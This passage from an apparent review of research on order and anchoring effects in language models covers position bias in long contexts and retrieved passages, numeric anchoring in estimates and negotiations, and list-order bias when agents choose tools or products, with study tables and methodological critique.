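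Removing the solutions from the surrounding problems made the task harder even for the stronger models. With only 8,000 tokens of unsolved problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 100% when the target problem was at the end to 68% when it was in the middle, and GLM-5.1's fell from 100% to 64%. When the experimenters added a second copy of the target problem at the end, all nine models came within four points of their normal accuracy at this length.

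The models could evidently do the maths, but they often seem to have answered the wrong question. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. In a prompt with dozens of unanswered questions, the last is the natural one to answer, so position is also a cue about which question to answer. Part of the drop may not be an order effect in the strict sense.

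In other long-context tests, models do as well or even better with material in the middle. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that Claude was no worse at looking up structured facts about drugs, their targets and laboratory tests when they were in the middle of its context window, even when the facts filled 97.5% of the window. Each query had a unique combination of names to search for, which probably makes retrieval easier than finding a passage on a topic. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark with tasks at several levels of detail, accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level tasks was highest when the answer was near the start or end of a document. But when the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectives.

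### Retrieved documents and distracting passages

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which search software selects passages from a large collection and puts them in the model's context. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues argue in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) that the position of passages has little effect on these systems' accuracy in practice, even though it matters in controlled tests.

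Their explanation is based on distracting passages, which look relevant but do not contain the answer. To measure how distracting a passage was, they showed the model only that passage and calculated the probability that it would answer the question instead of saying the passage contained no answer. They called a passage a hard distractor if this probability was above 80% and a weak one if it was below 20%. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B one relevant passage and four distractors. The table shows its accuracy.

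| Distractors | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard, placed 3rd | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| One hard, placed 5th | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

With weak distractors only, accuracy has the familiar U-shape, but the difference between the best and worst positions is less than four points. Adding one hard distractor lowers accuracy by more than that wherever it is placed, and the drop is usually larger at the end than in the middle. Bad evidence misleads this model most in the positions where the model makes the best use of good evidence.

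In real search results, relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top because both resemble the question. With the stronger type of search software, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results. Moving the top results into the model's favoured positions therefore gives both kinds of passage more influence on the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this with the top five results, using the search ranking, its reverse, a random order and two orders designed around the model's preferences. Across four models, none of the other orders did significantly better or worse than the random one. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, for example, stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. A position effect found by surrounding one relevant passage with harmless filler can thus largely disappear from average accuracy when the model is given real search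 results.

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what the averages leave out, though it does not respond to this argument directly. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B five retrieved passages, including one with the answer, and kept that passage in a fixed place while reordering the others. Over 1,000 questions, the reordering produced an answer that conflicted with the evidence in 51% of cases when the right passage came first and 84% when it came last.

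The same paper compares average accuracy in the search software's order and in a random order, for seven modified versions of the model on three sets of questions. Shuffling lowered accuracy by less than three points in 16 of the 21 comparisons, and by 5.7 points at most. The two papers are compatible because average accuracy can stay nearly the same while reordering changes the answers to many questions. Cuconasu and colleagues' result is good evidence against working on a clever order to raise average accuracy, but it does not show that reordering would leave a user's answer unchanged.

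The papers also differ on which end is better. Cuconasu and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B did best with the relevant passage last, while *Stable-RAG* found that Llama 3 8B failed least often with it first. Both positions were next to the question, which Cuconasu and colleagues put after the passages and *Stable-RAG* put before them. Closeness to the question may explain both results, although the papers also tested different models.

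Position can also affect the answer before the model reads any passages, if the search software favours documents with the relevant text in a particular place. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the search software while keeping the answering model and its prompt fixed. Answers were better when the relevant text was where the program favoured it. With one passage retrieved per question, an index of position sensitivity was 0.448 for the most biased program and 0.104 for a program trained on data with answers spread evenly across positions. Shuffling the retrieved passages cannot reveal this problem, because the passage with the answer may not be among them.

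### What predicts a large effect

A question's difficulty for the model is the most consistent predictor of whether order changes the answer. The four models Hanna and Feng tested changed their answers on 20% to 55% of MMLU questions but only 6% to 30% of the easier ARC-Challenge questions. Questions on the two tests usually had the same number of options, and each model was more stable on the easier test, as the additive model predicts. More reasoning helped mainly on hard questions. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised Gemini Pro 3.1's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, the share of changed answers fell from 41% to 28% on hard medical questions and stayed at about 11% on the easier MMLU-Pro.

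Longer lists can also strengthen the effect, as they did in Lin and colleagues' tests, but difficulty can matter more than length. Gemini Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 10% of MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options, but on 29% of questions in MathVision, a visual mathematics test with only four or five options.

More capable models generally change their answers less often when material is reordered. Across the 18 models that Paruchuri and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between ability and the share of changed answers was about −0.95, although they estimated both from the same trials and many of the models are related. Overall ability still does not predict how a model will handle a particular kind of material. ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answers least often of the 18 when the researchers reordered answer options, but three times as often as Gemini Pro 3.1 when they reordered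 ranked documents. Evaluators therefore need to test the kind of material that the system will use.

Reordering changed answers most often when questions mixed text and images, and least often when they used sets of images. However, some mixed questions had 13 to 17 separate pieces, while the image sets had at most six, so it is hard to tell how much the type of material itself matters. The type of answer also matters. Reordering worked examples changed the Gemini models' results on at most 0.5% of school maths problems, but on 32% to 54% of programming problems, where many different answers can be correct.

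A model's stated confidence can understate how often a new order will change its answers. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models how confident they were in their answers to medical questions, and treated 90% confidence, for example, as implying a 10% chance that a new order would change the answer. Every model changed its answers more often than its confidence implied, by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

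## How an earlier number pulls a later estimate

Most anchoring experiments change a number in the context rather than the order of its contents. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel gave no information about the United Nations.

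The anchoring index expresses this effect as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the estimates did not follow the anchors at all, and an index of 1 means they moved as far as the anchors did. The index cannot show whether the high anchor raised the estimates or the low anchor lowered them. To find out, an evaluator must also ask the question with no anchor.

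### How strongly anchors affect models

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in two ways. For 60 questions, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated it. For another 40, the model read an irrelevant statement, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114, before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. Models answered each question 100 times per condition. A higher-or-lower question counted as anchored if the two groups of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. The table shows five of the models, all of which now have successors.

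| Model | Anchoring index, higher-or-lower questions | Share of these questions anchored | Share anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Human studies usually find an anchoring index of 0.4 to 0.6, according to Huang and colleagues, so the larger models were less anchored than people typically are. Irrelevant numbers affected them less than higher-or-lower questions did. This difference may be partly reasonable, because someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably didn't pick the figure at random.

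The scoring tends to exaggerate the effect because the researchers took the absolute value of the index, so estimates that moved away from the anchor also counted as anchoring. For irrelevant numbers, they counted any significant change that averaged more than 20% in either direction. Qwen3's 5% is two questions out of 40, which could be chance.

### What the model already knows

Anchors influence a model most when it has little other information. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, questions about real quantities and about invented commodities. Anchoring was exactly zero for the real quantities and nearly total for the invented commodities. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study did not change this. However, the anchor is the only figure available for an invented commodity, and Bose accepts that using it may be rational.

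A model's resistance to an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models*, found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and that unsure models are susceptible even when they are accurate. The additive model of choice predicts this if an anchor adds a bonus to the log-odds of answers near it, because a wrong answer can also lead the alternatives by more than the bonus.

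A low anchoring index on factual questions may show only that the model could already answer them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested recent models on 50 factual questions, but dropped GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash from the formal anchoring tests because a preliminary round showed that they could already answer so many of the questions. An agent deciding what to offer for a used sofa has no such answer to recall, so its index on factual questions may be a poor guide to how it will bargain.

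### Irrelevant and informative anchors

A sound reasoner should ignore a number from a wheel of fortune but use one from a reliable source, unless it already has better information. The index alone therefore doesn't show whether a judgment is good, because a value of 0.9 would be alarming if the number came from the wheel but reasonable if it came from the reliable source.

To separate the two, Jhang presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. The anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. Because the anchors were a fixed ratio apart, the index used logarithms, dividing the log of the ratio between the estimates by the log of the ratio between the anchors. If the true answer is 90, for example, the anchors are 135 and 60, and estimates of 99 and 88 give an index of ln(99/88)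 / ln(135/60), or about 0.15.

When the numbers were presented as random, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, which ran without reasoning. Subtracting this index from the one for the reliable source shows how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of source. A model that follows random numbers as closely as Qwen3-8B did can hardly give a reliable source much more weight. A model that ignores both may already know the answer, and would be right to ignore them here because the "reliable" figures were deliberately wrong.

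Many of the numbers an agent sees are informative. If one Mexican restaurant quotes 40 dollars a head, that is evidence of what the next will charge, whereas its table number is not. When a model grades other models' answers, earlier scores are usually evidence of quality too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) removed that information by drawing the earlier scores at random, and reports that they still influenced the models' grading. As with shuffled search results, a model that has not been told the scores are random may have good reason to rely on them.

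### Where the effect arises

Sampled answers give only a rough picture of an anchor's influence. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) instead calculated the probability that each of six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. The questions were variations on the United Nations question, such as what percentage of member countries are Asian. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised the average of this distribution by about 7 percentage points. The medians in the 1974 human experiment differed by 20 points, but that experiment used a different question, so the comparison is rough.

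Valencia-Clavijo also divided each prompt into four parts and scored the answers with every combination of parts present or absent. The anchor's contribution, called a Banzhaf value, was the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor was added. In GPT-Neo 125M, the high anchor often raised the estimate while making a smaller contribution than the low one. This can happen because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers. An anchor that made every answer equally more likely would increase the contribution without moving the estimate, so the contribution is a poor measure of how far an anchor pulls an estimate.

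Huang and colleagues studied where anchoring occurs inside Llama 3.1 8B. On ten questions where the model had shown anchoring, they disrupted its processing, then restored the representation of one token at one layer to see how far the original answer returned. Restoring the anchor's tokens made a difference only before the middle layers, so they describe anchoring as shallow.

That conclusion does not hold for every model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied two versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) and one without. They used 100 estimation questions, each with nine numerical options that included the right answer and both anchors. Each prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, and a control version replaced the number in that sentence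 with a string of Xs of the same token length. To reduce position and label biases, they averaged the behavioural results over 20 random orders of the options.

All four models shifted towards the anchors. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a low anchor cut the odds of the correct option over the anchor option by a factor of about 40 on average, compared with about 2 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Such a shift does not always change which option the model chooses, so counting wrong answers would miss some of the effect.

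The researchers then ranked the connections between the network's components by their estimated contribution to the shift. They kept the top-ranked connections as they were in the control run, replaced the rest with their values from the anchored run, and measured how much of the original preference for the right answer remained. The important connections were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but earlier in the Llama models. The shallow effect that Huang and colleagues found may be specific to Llama.

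Low and high anchors seem to work through much the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, and connections chosen for low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Connections transferred less reliably between versions of a model. For low anchors in the original Qwen model, the top 5% restored 92% of the difference when chosen from that model, but 29% when chosen from its instruction-tuned version. A fix that targets particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

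Anchoring can go undetected when a model has few options to choose from. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions, but with two options they did so on only 2%.

### Remedies and reasoning

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models, with uneven results. Without a remedy, Llama 3.1 8B was anchored on 35% of all questions. Asking it to think carefully made almost no difference, and giving it relevant background knowledge raised the figure to 51%. Having it set a standard for its answer before giving one worked best, lowering the figure to 25%, but did nothing for Qwen2.5 7B, which stayed at about 40%.

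Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one also reduced the bias in one model and increased it in another. In Jhang's tests, the index for irrelevant numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring in the 2025 test of 11 models, but they were also among the most capable, so knowledge could explain some of the difference. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on 30 management decisions covering six biases. Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the same direction as in people, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. However, this was a weak test of long reasoning, because GPT-5.1 used just under 120 reasoning tokens on average whatever limit Kraishan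 set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at most.

Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five of Kraishan's anchoring scenarios (p = 0.057). Five scenarios are too few to establish that this works, but it is easy to try.

### Anchors in bargaining

An anchor can affect what an agent pays in a negotiation. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with each other over 161 items from an online marketplace, with 322 negotiations in each of three conditions. In the first, the seller chose its own opening price. In the second, the seller was told to open above its target price. In the third, the buyer was also warned about this tactic.

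Across four models, the instruction raised the agreed price by roughly 26% to 44% of the gap between the two sides' target prices. With the warning, the increase was 15% to 31% of that gap. In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when the seller opened at $2,750.

In that example, raising the opening price by 200 dollars raised the final price by 300, which is more than one would expect from anchoring alone. This is only one pair of negotiations, but it points to a weakness in the design, because an instruction to open high might also make the seller concede less later. An evaluator could avoid this by scripting the seller's later offers and changing only the first. Even then, a high opening price may be evidence of what the seller will accept, so a buyer that responds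 to it is not necessarily making a mistake.

Reasoning reduced the instruction's effect on some buyers. Without a warning, the instruction raised the price paid by OpenAI's o1 by about 28% of the gap between the targets, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. With a warning, the increases were 14% for o1 and 22% for GPT-4o. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, had a smaller increase than its base model without a warning (18% against 29%), and with a warning it paid no more than usual.

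In 32 of 50 negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined, GPT-4o buyers reported greater satisfaction when the seller had opened high, even though they paid more. The researchers suggest that the buyers treated the seller's concession as a success. Asking the agents about the outcome would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Anchoring also affects some agents that set prices. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5 in a pricing scenario, and none for the other models tested. Those models gave the same answer in every run, so 20 repetitions added no more evidence than one. An anchor's influence can also appear only after a follow-up question, so an evaluator who records only the first answer can miss it. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" often led Claude to abandon its own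 recommendation for a suggested price, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

### Testing the number and its position separately

Comparing high and low anchors changes the number in the prompt but not its position, so a difference in estimates does not by itself establish an order effect. Huang and colleagues, Valencia-Clavijo, and Owusu and colleagues all put the anchor before the final question. Their results show that the number affects the estimate, but not whether putting it first contributes to that effect.

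To test whether a number's position matters, an evaluator can put the same high and low numbers before the question in some trials and after it in others, then calculate the anchoring index for each position. If the index drops from 0.36 before the question to 0.05 after it, most of the effect depends on the number coming first, while a drop to only 0.34 would mean that position hardly matters. The causal mask gives some reason to expect a difference, since a number can change how the model represents the question only if it comes before the question. But a number after the question is closer to the answer, which could give it more influence. Placing the number much earlier in the context, for example in an old tool result, would show whether distance weakens its effect.

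Another design puts both numbers in every prompt and swaps their order. Suppose two restaurants quote 25 and 60 dollars a head, and the agent then has to make an offer to a third. Both quotes are evidence about local prices, but their order gives no information about prices if the evaluator randomizes it. An agent that offers more when the 60-dollar quote comes first is giving the earlier number more weight. The same swap works for anchors that are not numbers, such as a first search result or a user's mistaken suggestion. It does not work if the agent accepts the first offer before seeing the second.

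## How list order changes which tool or product an agent picks

When an agent picks one weather service out of five or one mousepad out of eight, several of the options would often suit the user, who may never notice that list order decided the choice. The order matters more to sellers, because an agent that favours one position sends its business to whichever seller is listed there. If some options are worse than others, favouring a position can also cost the user money or lead the agent to call a tool that can't do the job.

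The size of the order effect varies across experiments. In some, agents pick the first of two options nearly every time, while in others they spread their choices more evenly than people do.

### Tools that do the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on tools from an online marketplace where companies sell access to services such as translation and weather forecasts. They sorted the tools into ten groups of five, so that all the tools in a group did the same job. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. The model read a request and the five tool descriptions, reasoned briefly and called at most one tool. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

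With five tools, a model with no position bias would take a fifth of its picks from each slot. The researchers scored the bias as the share of picks that would have to move to other slots to make the split even, a measure called total variation distance. A model that picks the first tool 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time scores 0.4, because 40% of its picks would have to move. The highest possible score is 0.8, for a model that always picks the same slot. The researchers scored preferences for particular tools the same way.

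| Model | Position bias | Preference for particular tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 | 0.330 |

All seven models are now out of date, but they show how widely position bias can vary on one task. The models mostly favoured tools near the top of the list. Position bias was usually strong in groups where no tool dominated and weak in groups where one did. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the rotation puts each tool in every slot equally often, so a model that always calls the same tool must pick every slot equally often. The additive model of choice also predicts the pattern.

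The researchers also averaged the two scores into one figure for each model, which is harder to interpret. A model that always picked the first tool listed would score 0.4, and so would a model that always picked the same tool wherever it appeared, but shuffling the list would even out only the first model's picks.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, showed agents two identical listings in some trials, so differences in name or description could not affect the choice. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models, both picked the first listing about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or roughly 86% of the time against 14%. This doesn't hurt the user, because the listings are the same. But if two companies offered equally good tools and agents chose at the same rates, the tool listed first would get about six times as many calls.

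### Eight products on a page

The most detailed measurements for products come from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, in which Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied AI shoppers in a simulated online shop called ACES. The model receives an image of a page with eight products in two rows of four and names the one it would buy. It cannot scroll, read reviews or go back and forth between products, so the experiment covers only the choice from one page.

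On each trial, the researchers shuffled the products' positions to separate the effect of position from that of popularity. In a real shop, popular products tend to be near the top, so an agent that buys from the top row may just be buying popular products. The researchers also made random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added badges such as "Sponsored" to random products.

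The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit, which extends the additive model from two options to any number. Each product gets a score:

score = row + column + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product constant

The product constant represents the part of a mousepad's appeal that stays the same on every page. The probability that the agent picks a product is e raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the eight products' scores. The analysis finds the coefficients that best fit the agent's choices. The table gives the coefficients from the researchers' slides, with position coefficients measured relative to the bottom row and the fourth column.

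| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.222 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |

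All three models favoured products in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any other product by e^1.224, or about 3.4. The shop's "Overall Pick" endorsement gave a smaller boost.

The same equation includes price, so its coefficients can also express the value of the top row in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product to the top row offsets multiplying its price by x when 1.623 × ln(x) = 1.224, which gives x = 2.13. The top row was therefore worth a price rise of about 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two figures are near the limits of the data, since only about one in a hundred of the random price changes doubled a price. Ratings give a more cautious comparison. The top row was worth about a quarter of a star with Claude Sonnet 4, an eighth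 with GPT-4.1 and a sixteenth with Gemini.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such values more directly. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sales line such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model picked it only half the time. The line's value is the price rise at that point. This method can distinguish between lines that seem equally strong when prices are equal. In six of the conditions, models chose the product with the line at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the lines' values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

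Buecheler and colleagues also applied the method to the order of the options, which the shop controls rather than the seller. They report that models picked the first option too often, and they left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices. They also warn that a bias towards the first option can look like indifference. Their design put the product with the sales line first in half the trials, so a model that always picks the first product would pick the one with the line half the time at every price. The method would then give the line a value of zero, although the model had ignored the price as well as the line.

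### Different models and pages favour different slots

The next table shows the share of picks that the ACES coefficients imply for each slot when the products are equally attractive. An even split would be 12.5%. In the grid, slots 1 to 4 are the top row from left to right, and slots 5 to 8 are the bottom row. The researchers repeated the experiment with a plain text list of eight products, as a shop might send directly to an agent, and the table includes those results too.

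| Model and format | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, grid | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 30% | 16% | 16% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, grid | 39% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, text | 27% | 11% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 11% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, grid | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |
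| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | 16% | 14% | 22% | 8% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 11% |

No slot in the grid is best for every model. A seller in the top left corner would get about three times an even share of GPT-4.1's purchases but slightly less than an even share of Claude Sonnet 4's. The preferred slot also depends on the format. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row in the grid, but in the text list it preferred the first product most and each later one less. Because the bias also appears in text, it is not just a result of how models process images. However, the text list numbered its products, so some of the preference for the first slot may be a preference for the number 1.

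A paid placement can help or hurt the seller, depending on the format. In the grid, the "Sponsored" badge offset only a small part of the advantage products got from the top row with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, although it nearly cancelled the smaller advantage with Gemini. In the text list, the badge lowered GPT-4.1's score for a product by 1.815, while first place raised it by 1.078, so a sponsored product at the top would do worse than the same product at the bottom without the badge.

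These agents had some reason to trust the top row, since nobody told them that the positions were random. Allouah and colleagues partly addressed this by telling the models to ignore position, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. Also telling them to prioritize price weakened it further. At least some of the preference therefore doesn't seem to come from a considered judgment that shops put their best products first.

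A model update can also change which positions an agent prefers, even if the user changes nothing. During the ACES experiments, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had favoured the bottom row, with the final release, which favoured the top row. Sales of individual products also shifted sharply. An estimate of position bias therefore applies only to the model version tested. A later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again reports that position effects differ between models.

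Models also differ in which position they favour when choosing tools. In an exploratory part of Wang's study, models chose between two neutral descriptions of the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models picked the first in at least 80% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 21%, favouring the second about as strongly as some of the others favoured the first. Averaging the results across these models would understate the bias of almost all of them.

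More recent models still differ in how much order affects their choices. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the two attributes reversed the choice in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always choosing the same position, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.07 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45. GPT-5.6 Terra's reversals must have favored each position at different times and largely cancelled out. The task involved no tools or products, and the first attribute was always labeled A, so the results are only indirect evidence of how these models would choose tools or products.

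### Near-ties and clear winners

Order also matters less when the agent has a good reason to prefer one option. GPT-5.4-nano's preference for the first slot fell from 72 points with identical listings to 47 with listings that differed but were equally suitable. GPT-5.4-mini's preference was 78 points with the equally suitable listings, as large as with identical ones. When one of the tools did not cover the region or language in the request, order made no difference, and neither of these small models ever picked that tool.

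A small difference can decide an agent's choice if it is easy to see. In another ACES test, one of eight nearly identical listings was 1% cheaper than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in only 0.5% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.0% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. The coefficients from the main experiment imply a much smaller effect, with a 1% price cut raising a product's share of Claude Sonnet 4's picks from 12.5% to about 12.7%. The likely reason is that a model can compare near-copies on price alone but has to weigh a better rating against a lower price when products differ, which leaves more room for position to affect the result.

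The difference between the money values in the two shopping studies fits this explanation. In ACES, where the products on a page differed in many respects, the "Overall Pick" badge was worth a price rise of 92% with Claude Sonnet 4. In Buecheler and colleagues' audit, where the two products started with the same price and specifications, even the strongest sales lines were mostly worth less than 22%. The studies used different models and endorsements, so other explanations are possible. Still, any percentage given for the value of the top slot should come with a description of the products around it.

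How easily an agent can see a difference between tools matters as much as how important the difference is. In some of Wang's trials, one tool had a numerical limit that made it useless for the request. For example, the user wanted to email 120 people, but one tool could send to only 3 recipients and the other to 500. Wang also added praise to the weaker tool's description. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 49% of these trials, and it now favoured the second slot by 71 percentage points. These figures imply that it was right about 85% of the time when the capable tool came second and 14% of the time when it came first.

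This is the clearest case in which list order decided whether an agent did its job. It also shows the limits of the additive model, because a fixed bonus for the first slot cannot explain both this result and the same language model's strong preference for that slot when the listings were identical. When Wang removed the praise and put the limits in separate fields, the model picked the capable tool 88% of the time and the gap between slots shrank to 20 points. Wang made this breakdown after seeing the data, and it covers only four kinds of task, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

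Other features of a listing can outweigh its position. GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool with heavy praise 98% of the time even when it came second, while a plain listing in first place got 76% of picks. For GPT-5.4-mini, praise and position had about the same effect. In an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the one with the most promotional description in every trial, regardless of its position. A test with that list would find no position bias in these models, although all three strongly favoured the first of two neutral listings.

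### Agents and human shoppers

People also favour some positions over others, so an agent with a position bias is not necessarily a worse shopper than its user. Studies that compare agents with people have reached opposite conclusions.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that people were much less sensitive to order than agents were. The researchers used ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an agent reads them. They gave each of 17 models two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked it to put the better product in the cart. The products in each of the 50 pairs came from the same category and had similar prices and ratings. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between these products. Order changed people's choices by 4 percentage points. Effects on the agents reached more than 90 points, but that range covers ratings, prices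 and sales messages as well as order.

The people and the agents did slightly different tasks. The people used an interface designed for choosing between two products, while the agents had to move between tabs. A trial ended as soon as the agent put anything in the cart, so an agent could buy the first product without opening the second. An order effect here may therefore combine a preference for the first product with a failure to look at the second. A record of which pages the agent opened would help distinguish the two.

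List order probably has less effect when users say what they want. The main trials gave the agents no preferences, so they had to decide for themselves what made one product better. The MIT Media Lab, where the project is based, reports that agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule.

In two other studies, people appeared more biased than agents. One is the herding experiment described earlier, in which people and AI agents chose songs. The other, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on real shoppers. Both people and agents were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller for agents, which also searched more extensively.

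The effort of reading may explain much of this disagreement. People can easily compare two products, so they have little reason to stop after the first, but a long list of songs or products is tedious to read and many people stop early. An agent can easily read the whole list. The 4-point effect in Cherep and colleagues' study is therefore probably a poor guide to how much rank affects people in a real shop, and their comparison is weak evidence about longer lists.

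In Wadi and Ma's sessions, however, agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list, a pattern the human shoppers did not show. This resembles the U-shaped curve in question answering, but it arises earlier, when the agent decides which listings to open.

List order can also matter less when an agent can gather more information before choosing. In Bansal and colleagues' Magentic Marketplace, agents could write to several businesses before committing to one. Frontier models chose almost evenly among the listed businesses, but offers that arrived first had a very large advantage. The order of the replies may therefore have mattered more than the order of the search results.

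### Reasoning effort

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how long the agents reason. Wadi and Ma ran their models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. More effort also reduced the disadvantage of middle listings in every model that showed one.

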